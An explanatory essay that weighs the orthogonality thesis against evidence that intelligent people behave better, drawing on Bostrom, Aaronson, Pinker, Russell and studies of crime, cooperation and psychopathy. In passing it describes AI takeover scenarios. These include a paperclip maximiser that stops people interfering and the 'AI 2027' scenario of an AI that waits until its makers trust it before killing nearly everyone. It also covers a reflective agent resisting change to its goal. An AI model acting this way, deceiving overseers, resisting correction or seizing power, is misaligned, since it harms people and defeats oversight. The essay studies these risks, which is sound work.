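# Does the human link between intelligence and morality undercut the orthogonality thesis?

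## The orthogonality thesis and the argument from human intelligence

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence and its ultimate aims can vary independently, so a very intelligent agent could have almost any aim, including a harmful or pointless one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Much of the concern about advanced AI rests on this thesis. If it is true, developers cannot rely on intelligence to bring good aims with it. They have to get the aims right separately, and a mistake would leave them with a very capable system working towards the wrong thing.

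Some critics of the orthogonality thesis observe that intelligent and educated people seem to be more cooperative and less violent, and that societies that learned to reason better also gave up slavery and other cruelties. They infer that a machine more intelligent than any human would probably be decent too. Defenders reply that some intelligent people have done great harm, and that humans share an evolved psychology which a machine need not have. People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for more than one claim, and how much the human pattern matters depends first on which claim is meant.

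### What Bostrom means

Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Someone who saves money to buy a house near her children wants the money and the house as means, while being near her children may be a final goal. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other ("orthogonal" means "at right angles"), where nearly every point represents an agent that could exist.

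His examples are deliberately silly. An artificial mind's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. "Paperclip maximiser" is now the usual name for a superintelligent system with a worthless goal. Such a system would use all its planning skill to make paperclips. It might understand people extremely well, and it would use that understanding to stop them from interfering. It could also kill people without hating them, because their bodies contain iron that it could turn into paperclips.

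Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, because it would lack the memory, and a highly intelligent system that urgently wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He thinks the main idea holds despite these exceptions.

Bostrom's thesis uses a narrow definition of intelligence, centered on skill at planning. He illustrates it with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the ordinary way except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be superb at planning. He chooses the narrow definition because it bears most directly on what a system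 will do. Someone could define intelligence to include wisdom about what is worth wanting, but the thesis would still apply to the ability that makes a machine powerful.

### Possible and likely

The term "orthogonality thesis" is used for two claims. The possibility claim is that a highly intelligent agent with harmful or pointless goals can exist. The likelihood claim is that intelligence does so little to make goals good that AI built by realistic methods may well end up with bad ones.

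Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis as a claim about possibility. In a footnote, he says that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is logically possible, but that it does not follow that anyone could easily give a superintelligent system a goal of their choosing, good or bad. He goes further elsewhere in the paper, saying it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with human-like values. This claim is about what developers are likely to produce, and it needs separate support.

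The name makes the two claims easy to confuse. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people who encounter "orthogonal" in a statistical setting tend to read it as "uncorrelated", which is a much stronger claim than that a combination can exist. The Alignment Forum's entry *Orthogonality Thesis* also distinguishes a weak form from a strong one, but its strong form is that a paperclip-making agent need not be twisted, inefficient or bad at reflecting on itself, and that the only difficulty in pursuing the goal comes from the goal itself. This differs from the likelihood claim, because a person could accept it and still expect developers to end up with decent machines.

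A correlation between intelligence and morality among humans cannot refute the possibility claim. Even if intelligent people are kinder on average, some are cruel, and a single case is enough to show that intelligence and cruelty can coexist. A rule without exceptions would show only that no human is both highly intelligent and cruel. The likelihood claim is more vulnerable to evidence from humans. If intelligence itself tends to make goals more decent, a developer who builds a very intelligent system by ordinary methods is more likely to get a good result than defenders of the thesis suppose.

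### The argument from human cases

Set out in steps, the critics' argument looks like this:

1. Among humans, greater intelligence and more education go with better conduct, and societies became less cruel as their members learned to reason better.
2. Part of the reason is that intelligence and learning change what people want for its own sake, as well as how well they get it.
3. The same process would work on a highly intelligent AI.
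4. A highly intelligent AI will therefore probably have decent final goals.

Intelligence may improve how people behave without changing what they want. An intelligent person may avoid fights because he sees that prison is unpleasant or because he has a good job to lose. In Bostrom's terms, he has found better means, but his ends may be no kinder than anyone else's. Such behavior gives no reason to expect decency from a machine that nobody could punish.

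Another argument holds that some moral truths motivate anyone who grasps them, so a sufficiently intelligent agent would see that making paperclips is not worthwhile. Bostrom replies that an agent could reason perfectly about means and ends yet lack whatever faculty is needed to understand such truths fully.

### Aaronson's "Pretty Large Angle Thesis"

In his 2023 blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives an unusually frank version of the argument from human cases. He was spending a year at OpenAI working on AI safety, and friends who feared an AI catastrophe kept asking why he was not more frightened.

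He fully accepts the possibility claim, and writes that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as there are people with IQs of 180, well versed in philosophy and science, who now care mostly about orgasms or heroin. But he denies that this is usual. When intelligence and goals diverge that far, he argues, "there was normally some effort spent prying them apart."

Aaronson's main argument is about education. If knowledge did nothing to improve people's goals, he argues, education would be good only for those who already shared one's values, and one ought to prefer that everyone else stay ignorant. He cannot accept that conclusion. He concedes that the world would be better if A. Q. Khan had never learned to build nuclear weapons. But he thinks that education has, on the whole, made people better at reaching their goals and has "also improved their goals", by widening their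 sympathies and leading to the abolition of slavery, the emancipation of women and individual rights. He also gives some examples from the Second World War. He therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis "in its practically-relevant version" and says he believes "at most" in what he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

The joke has a precise statistical meaning. Statisticians can treat two traits measured across a population as two arrows, with the correlation between the traits equal to the cosine of the angle between the arrows. A right angle gives a correlation of zero, an angle of 80 degrees gives about 0.17, and one of 60 degrees gives 0.5. Aaronson gives no figure, but a pretty large angle short of 90 degrees implies only a weak positive correlation.

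The argument from education has a gap, though, because education is not the same as intelligence in Bostrom's sense. Teachers and books pass on particular values along with skills, and their pupils already have some sympathy for others that education can widen. Education could therefore improve people's goals even if skill at planning did not, and someone can consistently believe that it does while accepting the likelihood claim for machines. To rule this out, Aaronson must also assume that a machine would respond to learning roughly as people do. That assumption is more plausible for a system that learns from human writing than for one programmed to count paperclips.

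Those who fear the paperclip maximiser suppose that it would master human moral philosophy more completely than any human, so that it could deceive people, yet would never use that learning to question its goal. Aaronson also challenges this assumption. He acknowledges that such a machine is possible but denies "that it's trivial."

The usual reply is that a system can understand what people want without wanting it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this reply in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had said that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell answers that the machine may well be aware of the trouble, but if its objective leaves out the things people are losing, the losses are "none of its concern". He gives the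 example of a self-driving car, which accepts any address as its destination and would not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 if it became a better driver. The example holds for a car, which does not reflect on its destination, but Aaronson's point was about a machine that could reflect.

A reflective machine deciding whether to change its final goal has to judge the change by the goal it has now. If that goal is to make paperclips, the change looks like a loss of paperclips. Russell raised the same point in a podcast conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat…* (2020), asking why an agent would start a process that ends with its present objectives unmet. He called this a philosophical puzzle because people's preferences do change, since nobody is born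 with those of an adult. Bostrom also notes that people change, and suggests that they may let their values drift because they do not know precisely what those values are.

The argument from human intelligence depends a good deal on whether advanced AI will have a fixed, explicit goal or something looser. Aaronson expects it may be looser. He notes that ChatGPT's goal could be described as "to be friendly" or "to predict the next word", or both or neither, and that future systems might have partial or malleable goals. If one of those goals were the pursuit of wisdom, he is "just enough of a moral realist" to think it would rule out harvesting people for iron. But this assumes the AI already has a good goal, so it is no evidence that intelligence would produce one. Aaronson still gives a probability of around 2% that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction,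 and he favours proceeding "with extreme caution".

### What Steven Pinker holds

Pinker's position is more complicated than the view that intelligence will make AI kind, although he has written at length on reason and moral progress and is a prominent sceptic about AI catastrophe.

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argued that better reasoning helped make people more moral. As part of his case, he proposed a "moral Flynn effect", in which the growth in abstract reasoning behind the twentieth-century rise in IQ scores (the Flynn effect) also helped improve moral judgement. In a 2021 interview with David Marchese, *Steven Pinker Thinks Your Sense of Imminent Doom Is Wrong*, he follows David Hume in saying that reason alone does not produce morality. But he argues that if a person cares about her own well-being, her well-being depends on what other people do, and she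 can make herself understood to them, she cannot justify treating them differently from how she expects them to treat her. There is no logical difference between "me" and "you", so something like the golden rule follows. His historical example is the English feminist Mary Astell, who took John Locke's words against arbitrary power and asked why people who accepted them did not apply them to women.

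Pinker's argument depends heavily on starting commitments that he calls "nonrational". A machine that was indifferent to well-being, or that no longer depended on how anyone treated it, would have no reason to take the first step. His account is also less about clever individuals than the label "moral Flynn effect" suggests. He told Marchese that people achieve rationality through community rules that make them collectively more rational than any one of them is. In Quillette's *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea That Ideas Change History* (2023), he gives the example of conquest. For millennia the victor kept the spoils, whereas Russia today cannot count on other nations to recognise its hold on Ukrainian territory. Norms could change in this way without anyone becoming more intelligent.

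Pinker agrees with Bostrom that an AI's goals are distinct from its intelligence. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) includes his remark that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself" and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He repeats it nearly word for word in a 2019 essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He means it as reassurance, since he thinks the urge to dominate comes from natural selection and has no necessary connection with intelligence. But the same reasoning implies that kindness has no necessary connection with intelligence either. Pinker accepts as much in the Future of Life Institute conversation, where he says that "the ability to reason doesn't by itself give you moral goals". He also describes the orthogonality thesis there as a "fancy-schmancy" name for Hume's distinction between what people want and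 how cleverly they pursue it.

By contrast, in a 2018 passage reposted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker calls a system "artificially stupid" if it makes paperclips while oblivious to every other goal, such as not turning human beings into paperclips. In the 2019 essay he calls such stories "self-refuting" because they need designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI yet idiotic enough to give it control of the universe untested. They also need an AI that can rewire brains yet misunderstands what its makers meant. He writes that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an add-on to it.

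It is hard to see how goals can lie outside intelligence if having only one goal is a failure of intelligence. It is fair to call a system stupid if it has several goals and neglects some of them, or if it misreads an instruction it is trying to follow. A paperclip maximiser does neither. It has a single goal and nothing to balance against it, so calling it stupid assumes that it has human goals and is failing to meet them. Russell said much the same directly to Pinker in 2020. He proposed that they stop using the word "intelligent", because Pinker was using it to mean behaving as people would wish. Russell said that there is no danger under that definition, but that the question of how to build such a system remains.

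Pinker's argument about engineers is stronger. He told Russell that even a car is designed to do more than get from A to B as fast as possible, since its makers also install brakes and a muffler. He agreed that a powerful optimiser with a single goal would be a menace, but doubted that anyone would put one in charge of anything. Russell replied that the number of goals doesn't matter, because together they amount to one ranking of possible futures, and the danger lies in whatever that ranking omits. Nobody listing human values would think to include the colour of the sky, yet many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. An optimiser will typically push omitted quantities to extreme values whenever doing so improves the listed ones even slightly, so a long list of goals would not help much if it still left out many more that belonged there.

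Pinker was not persuaded. He answered that the frightening stories all involve a single goal, and that designers would test a system thoroughly before giving it control. Russell doubted that testing would be enough, recalling that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault in the circuit. Yet he also said that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings. The two men are closer on the odds than their tone suggests. In these texts, Pinker rejects the likelihood claim because he trusts engineers and the safety culture around them. He does not claim in them that intelligence by itself would make an AI benevolent.

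Pinker returned to the subject after the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate on 26 September and stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios, beginning with the paperclip maximiser, are "preposterous". Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker had complained that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity of power, when any real system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that there is no compelling reason to expect a ceiling at the human level. He pointed out that mental abilities are correlated in people, and that researchers have found a similar pattern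 in rats and primates. He added that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

The evidence supports Alexander here, and it weakens one reason for dismissing a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, the idea that nothing could be so capable in every domain. But this evidence only concerns how far intelligence can go. A critic like Aaronson could accept all of it and still expect better goals to accompany better forecasts.

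On 23 November, Pinker (2026) opened his next reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, with a different scenario, taken from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. He also cited Alexander's own estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from one in five to one in three. In the scenario, a superintelligent AI waits until its makers believe they have solved the problem of its goals. It cures most diseases, ends poverty, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have got in its way. The scenario may have flaws, but its AI has not misunderstood anybody, so the charge of artificial stupidity does not apply.

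## What studies of people show about intelligence and moral conduct

Researchers have a great deal of evidence on whether intelligent people behave better. They have much less evidence on whether intelligence changes what people want for its own sake, because a court record or a move in a game shows what somebody did but not why.

### Crime

People who score higher on intelligence tests have fewer convictions for violence. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by…*, linked national registers covering 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. The men had taken an intelligence test at about 18, when they reported for compulsory military service. The researchers counted convictions between 1973 and 2009 for violent crimes such as assault, robbery and homicide, but left out sexual offences. Among the full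 brothers in the data, men with a violent conviction scored 0.72 of a standard deviation, or about 11 IQ points, below the rest.

The link could arise because a bad start in life both lowers test scores and leads to crime. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and the size of the town hardly changed the result, but those are crude measures of a childhood. Frisell and colleagues therefore also compared brothers, who share much of their upbringing. The regression coefficient for each point on the test's nine-point scale was −0.19 across unrelated men and −0.10 between full brothers.

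If 7% of men with a certain score have a violent conviction, a coefficient of −0.19 implies a rate of about 3% among men who score 15 IQ points higher. With a coefficient of −0.10, the rate would be about 5%.

Part of that drop comes from test error, which matters more when the people compared have similar scores. But Frisell and colleagues calculated that test error alone would probably have left a coefficient between −0.14 and −0.17. Something that brothers share must account for the rest, and they suggest it may be how the brothers' parents raised them. The link also weakened less in comparisons of half-brothers, especially those who grew up apart.

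About half of the original link remains when full brothers are compared, which gives the critics substantial support. But intelligence may not be the cause, because brothers also differ in their genes and in traits such as impulsivity, and the comparison cannot separate these differences from differences in test scores. Convictions are also an imperfect measure of violence. Frisell and colleagues think it likely that less intelligent offenders are easier to identify and do worse under questioning, which would exaggerate the link.

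### Cooperation

Even if intelligence prevents crime, it may do so by making people more prudent. Economists can study motives more directly with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which they can change how much a player gains by acting selfishly.

Two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, a selfish player does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

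When the game is repeated, cooperating can earn more than cheating. Suppose the chance of another round is always 0.75, so the game lasts four rounds on average, and the partner cooperates until she is cheated, then cheats in every later round. A player who always cooperates can expect 3 points a round, for a total of 12. A player who always cheats can expect a total of 8, with 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round. If the chance of another round is only 0.25, the expected totals are 4 for cooperating and 5.33 for cheating. In general, when the chance of another round is *p*, the expected total is 3/(1 − *p*) for cooperating and 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*) for cheating, and the two are equal when *p* is 0.5.

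A purely selfish player who can do this calculation will cooperate in the longer game and cheat in the shorter one, though her goal is the same in both. An observer who saw only the longer game might think she was a decent person.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, ran a similar experiment with students at the University of Warwick. They gave the students a test of abstract reasoning, then brought high scorers and low scorers back for separate sessions without telling them how they had been sorted. When the chance of another round was 0.75, the two groups first cooperated at similar rates. The high scorers' rate then rose to between 80% and 90%, while the low scorers' rate stayed at about 40%. When the chance was 0.5, both groups cooperated little, apart from one unusual session. Proto and colleagues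 concluded that more intelligent players "are not unconditional cooperators".

The payoffs in this experiment favored cooperation more than those in the example above. Each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 50 and the other player 12. Against an unforgiving partner, steady cooperation earned more on average than constant cheating even when the chance of another round was 0.5, by 96 points to 75. At 0.75, the totals were 192 and 125.

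But a real partner might cheat from the start, and a player who opens by cooperating then ends up 13 points worse off. If those are the only two kinds of partner, a selfish player in the longer game should open by cooperating when she thinks there is at least a 16% chance of meeting the cooperative kind. In the shorter game, where that chance must be at least 38%, the more intelligent players mostly stopped opening with cooperation.

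Other details suggest that the high scorers were more skilful rather than more caring. Much of the gap came from low scorers who cheated immediately after a round in which both players had cooperated, gaining 2 points at once but losing more later. In two other games, where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, the groups did about equally well once they had reached an agreement. Proto and colleagues asked the players afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, and found no significant difference between the groups.

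A follow-up experiment by some of the same economists fits this reading. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence, which reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The more intelligent players were less trusting of partners with lower intelligence scores.

Trust outside the laboratory also seems to depend on whether it is rewarded. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* reports a strong link between cognitive ability and trust in high-income countries, but a much weaker one in poorer countries. The researchers suggest that people in harsh surroundings have fewer chances to learn that trust brings rewards.

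One result is harder to explain by self-interest. Proto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which one player sent money to another, who could then send some back. The players met only once, so the second had nothing to gain by returning anything. More intelligent second players returned more than less intelligent ones when the first player had been generous, and less when the first player had been stingy. They may have carried over a habit that benefits them in everyday life, where people meet again. But they may also have cared more about fairness, and this is the sort of evidence the critics need.

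### Moral judgement and values

Psychologists have long looked for a direct link between intelligence and morality. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a historical review, goes back to a 1941 paper by Wiggam, who believed science had settled the matter. He reported that brighter children were more honest, citing tests of lying, cheating and stealing given to more than 10,000 pupils, but offered no evidence that the tests were reliable. He thought brilliant children choose the right conduct because they see that it promises the best consequences. If he was right, the children were good planners, and we can infer little from their honesty about whether they were kind.

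Later studies often found that gifted pupils scored higher on tests of moral reasoning. The review finds contradictory results and many weak methods in this literature, including a habit of treating "gifted" as a synonym for "intelligent". The tests are also a poor guide to conduct, because a person could reason well about a moral problem and still act badly. In the best-known test, people read a dilemma in which moral principles conflict, then rank the considerations that bear on it.

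Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016), in *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, told 129 six- to eight-year-olds stories about wrongs familiar to children: stealing sweets, hiding someone's belongings, refusing to share and picking on another child. The children's intelligence scores ranged from 82 to 145 but did not predict how bad they expected a wrongdoer to feel, or whether they gave moral reasons for that feeling. The sample was small and young, so the study could have missed a modest link.

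*Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) reports three studies of how adults respond to dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several. Intelligence was unrelated to willingness to make the sacrifice. This does not count much against the critics, since philosophers disagree about which answer is the moral one.

Surveys of values give mixed results. *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (Zakharin and Bates, 2025) measured the cognitive ability of 1,320 people and asked how strongly they endorsed six kinds of moral value, including care for others, equality, loyalty and respect for authority. People with higher scores rated all six as less important, according to GOOD's *A new study found that smarter people tend to care less about moral values*. If the critics' argument were right, we would expect them to rate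 at least care as more important.

But people who rate a value as less important on a questionnaire do not necessarily treat others worse. Intelligent people may just be more reluctant to agree with sweeping statements. The direction of causation is also unclear. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* raises the possibility that people who reject strong moral intuitions are drawn to intellectual work.

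A much larger survey gives some evidence for the opposite. Anglim and Marty (2024), in *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values*, used tests that 15,552 Australian adults took while applying for jobs. More intelligent applicants tended to put slightly more weight on thinking for themselves and on helping others, as PsyPost reported in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*. All the links were weak, and job applicants have a reason to present themselves well. The two surveys may not conflict, because researchers usually score the questionnaire that Anglim and Marty used by how much a person cares about one value relative to the others. Someone could therefore rank kindness high while feeling less strongly about values in general.

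Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*, describes research in which people with higher childhood intelligence scores held more socially progressive attitudes as adults. The link depended heavily on whether they had gone to college. Progressive attitudes are not the same as good conduct. Still, this is roughly what one would expect if intelligent people are quicker to absorb the values their teachers and fellow students already hold.

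### Callousness and manipulation

If intelligence made people's final goals kinder, intelligent people would be expected to be callous less often. Psychologists have studied three traits close to what defenders of the orthogonality thesis have in mind. Psychopathy involves a lack of empathy and remorse, often along with impulsive or antisocial conduct. Machiavellianism is a cold readiness to manipulate others, and narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance.

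*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples with 10,313 participants to test two opposing hypotheses. Under the "evil genius" hypothesis, clever people exploit others more because they can get away with it. Under the other, less intelligent people turn to manipulation because they cannot succeed by better means. The results supported neither hypothesis. The average correlations between intelligence and the three Dark Triad traits were between −0.05 and 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one.

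O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners and psychiatric patients and relied heavily on self-reports. A later meta-analysis, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, drew on 143 studies, many of which used a standard psychopathy checklist often applied in prisons. The correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was −0.075 across 34,253 people. The correlations for Machiavellianism and narcissism were about 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

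The small negative figure for psychopathy came mainly from its impulsive and criminal side. Superficial charm, grandiosity and manipulativeness seemed completely unrelated to intelligence. This is a problem for the critics because more intelligent people, though somewhat less reckless, are apparently just as willing to use others. Their lower recklessness may help explain the Swedish crime figures.

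One result in the later meta-analysis suggests a stronger link than the larger analysis found. Seven research teams supplied their original data, covering 966 people, and the correlation in the combined data was −0.32, though within most of the seven sets it was only around −0.1. Each set may have covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relationship, or the combined figure may partly reflect differences between the institutions the people came from. The larger analysis deserves more weight, but the discrepancy leaves some doubt about how weak the link is.

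### Intelligent villains

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often point to intelligent people who behaved terribly. Psychopaths are a natural group to consider because many of them appear to know what morality requires. In one experiment, psychopaths, other offenders and healthy volunteers judged a series of moral dilemmas. All three groups thought it worse to harm someone through physical contact than from a distance, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers matched that of the other two groups. The researchers suggested that psychopaths understand the difference between right and wrong but do not care about it.

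That conclusion may be too simple. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything. When researchers asked members of the public about frightening other people, those with strong psychopathic traits judged differently. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked some people what they themselves found acceptable and others what society would accept. The results suggest that psychopathy affects both a person's own standards and their understanding of other people's. Psychopaths probably understand morality less well than the first experiment implied, but still far better than their conduct suggests.

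The Nuremberg defendants are a more famous example. Gustave Gilbert, an American psychologist at the prison, gave 21 Nazi leaders a German version of a standard IQ test. Their average was about 128, compared with a general average of 100. Hermann Göring scored 138. The lowest score was 106, for Julius Streicher, who published the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, and the highest was 143, for the banker Hjalmar Schacht, whom the tribunal acquitted. Intelligence did not prevent these men from serving a murderous regime. The results do not suggest that it made anyone crueller, since people who rise to the top of a modern state would probably score well whatever its aims.

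In *Criminal Genius* (2016), the criminologist James Oleson compared 465 people whose IQs averaged about 149 with 756 whose IQs averaged 115. He asked them about 72 offences, ranging from abusing privileges at work to homicide, and was surprised when the high-IQ group admitted to more. *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) covered eight violent offences and found that the high-IQ group reported more offending and more arrests but fewer convictions. This supports the suspicion that conviction records understate offending by intelligent people.

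The sample is too unusual to overturn the Swedish findings, however. Most of the group belonged to an exclusive high-IQ society, according to Quartz's *Why do highly intelligent people commit crimes*, and Oleson also recruited prisoners. He had to estimate some IQ scores from education or occupation. The offences include copying copyrighted material, and the "violent" list includes attempting suicide. People who join such a society and then answer a postal questionnaire about their crimes may differ from other intelligent people in many ways. According to a Rutgers review of his book, Oleson's explanation is that people with extremely high IQs may have weak social bonds because they find it hard to form relationships.

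One intelligent villain is enough to support the possibility claim but doesn't show how common such people are. The correlations allow a rough estimate. If both traits follow a bell curve and the relationship is equally strong at every level, a correlation of −0.075 implies that about 0.65% of people with an IQ of 130 would be among the most psychopathic 1% of the population. That rate is only a third lower than in the population as a whole. With the disputed figure of −0.32, the share would be about 0.09%, which is more than nine-tenths lower. So the human evidence on the likelihood claim depends a good deal on which correlation is right, as well as on what causes it.

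Aaronson replies to the Nazi examples that the Nazis with doctorates and professorships were "mostly mediocrities" who resented better colleagues, such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. The Allies had John von Neumann, Alan Turing, Enrico Fermi and many others. Aaronson calls the war "a gargantuan, civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis" and says the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted more intelligent and thoughtful people.

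The claim about mediocrity is too strong. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark had both won the Nobel Prize in physics, and both publicly supported Hitler in 1924, long before it could help their careers. They were certainly resentful, but they were not second-rate physicists. Aaronson says that Martin Heidegger is exactly the sort of philosopher he would have expected to become a Nazi. But Heidegger was one of the most influential philosophers of the twentieth century, and deciding afterwards that someone's work was bad is too easy a way to set aside awkward cases.

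Aaronson is right that the Allies gained an extraordinary number of brilliant scientists, but many of them did not choose between the two sides on moral grounds. The Nazis began dismissing Jewish academics in 1933, and Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work on the atomic bomb, lost his post in Germany because his mother was Jewish. The Nazis would not have let him work for them whatever his values were. His case shows that persecuting talented people can be a serious mistake, which gives an ambitious tyrant a reason to be more selective about whom he persecutes, but it does not show that talent makes people good.

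Wernher von Braun, who was not Jewish, stayed in Germany. He joined the SS and developed the V-2 rocket, which concentration camp prisoners built under murderous conditions. After the war he moved to the United States and designed the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon.

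## Whether a pattern among humans can be extended to machines

The people in the Swedish registers and the Warwick experiments had a great deal in common, and a machine might share none of it. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis therefore argue that humans are the wrong reference class for AI, meaning the wrong group of cases from which to generalise to a new one. Their argument has four steps:

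1. Humans share a brain design, social emotions and a long upbringing, so their basic motives differ little compared with the motives that possible minds could have.
2. The link between intelligence and good conduct among humans may depend on those shared motives.
3. An AI may lack them.
4. The human link is therefore weak evidence about how an intelligent AI would behave.

A made-up example shows how a correlation can depend on something that everyone in a group shares. Suppose each extra point of intelligence improves a person's conduct by *s* points, where *s* measures how much she cares about other people. If nearly everyone has an *s* close to 1, researchers will find that conduct improves by about a point per point of intelligence, and they may conclude that intelligence makes agents better. But however many people with the same *s* they studied, they could not discover that extra intelligence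 would do nothing for the conduct of an agent with an *s* of 0 and would make an agent with a negative *s* more harmful.

### How alike human minds are

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential proponent of the view that advanced AI could be catastrophic, gives a biological argument for the first step in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). A complex organ or instinct needs many genes that work together. If it needs six genes, each carried by 10% of the population, only one person in a million will have the full set, so natural selection can hardly favour it. Such machinery has to evolve gradually, with each gene becoming nearly universal before genes that depend on it can spread. Everyone therefore ends up with the same complex machinery, and individuals differ mostly in small adjustments to it. Yudkowsky thinks this applies to brains too, and points out that people in every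 known culture seem to feel joy, fear and anger.

Commenters on the essay objected that the rule is too strict. A gene can spread even if only a fifth of the population has the gene it depends on, and selection can preserve several types within one species if each type does best when it is rare. Shared machinery can also vary greatly in strength. Nearly everyone can feel pity, but some people feel much more than others, and psychopaths seem to feel very little.

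This variation allows a partial test of the second step in humans. If the link depends on caring about others, intelligence should improve callous people's conduct less than other people's, except where good conduct serves their own interests. The correlations between intelligence and psychopathy do not test this, because they measure how much the two occur together, not how intelligence affects people who are already callous.

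Bostrom argues that humans are similar to one another by comparing the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the slapstick comedian Benny Hill. He says their personalities seem vastly different to us because we are used to judging people against other people. An observer who saw their brains side by side might be unable to tell whose was whose. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that seemingly small differences can profoundly affect how a brain works, so the comparison is more an illustration of his point than proof of it.

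Yudkowsky pictures humanity as a tiny dot in a much larger space of possible minds. Even counting only minds that a trillion bits could specify, there could be as many as 2 to the power of a trillion. Any one of them could disprove a claim about all of them, or prove a claim that at least one has some property.

This is good support for the possibility claim, but it supports the likelihood claim much less, because developers do not choose designs at random. Nearly all strings of a trillion bits would do nothing useful as programs. The likelihood claim depends on how much goals vary among the systems that developers might plausibly build, and we cannot infer that from the size of the whole space.

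Bostrom's comparison with aliens is more helpful because it concerns where motives come from. An intelligent alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury and its offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might also be loyal to its group and resent freeloaders. An AI need not care about any of these things for their own sake. Bostrom allows that an AI copied in detail from a human brain might inherit human motives. Language models learn from human writing, which is a much less direct way to inherit them, and only evidence about the models can show how much is passed on.

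### Living among equals

People also live among others who are roughly as powerful as they are. Even a dictator depends on guards and officials who could turn on him. This gives intelligent people a selfish reason to behave well. Similarly, players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can benefit from cooperating because a cheated partner can retaliate. A player who could do as well alone as with a partner would lose nothing by cheating, however many rounds remained.

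A far more powerful AI might be in that player's position. Bostrom allows that people might be able to set up a situation in which an AI whose only goal is to calculate pi serves that goal best by promoting human welfare. But if the AI came to expect that destroying humanity would let it calculate more digits, he writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more hopeful. If an agent's whole environment consisted of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation might become a value on which all such agents converged. The useful question would then be which values agents are likely to develop under given conditions. Developers could perhaps train AI systems among equals so that the systems came to value cooperation for its own sake. But a system that had only learned that cooperation benefits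 it would behave the same way until it no longer had any equals.

### What defenders have to explain

Humans and machines clearly differ, but it is harder to show that the differences matter here. Humans are the only advanced minds that anyone has studied at length. If more intelligent people tend to behave better, critics of the orthogonality thesis can fairly ask why, and why the same reason would not apply to AI.

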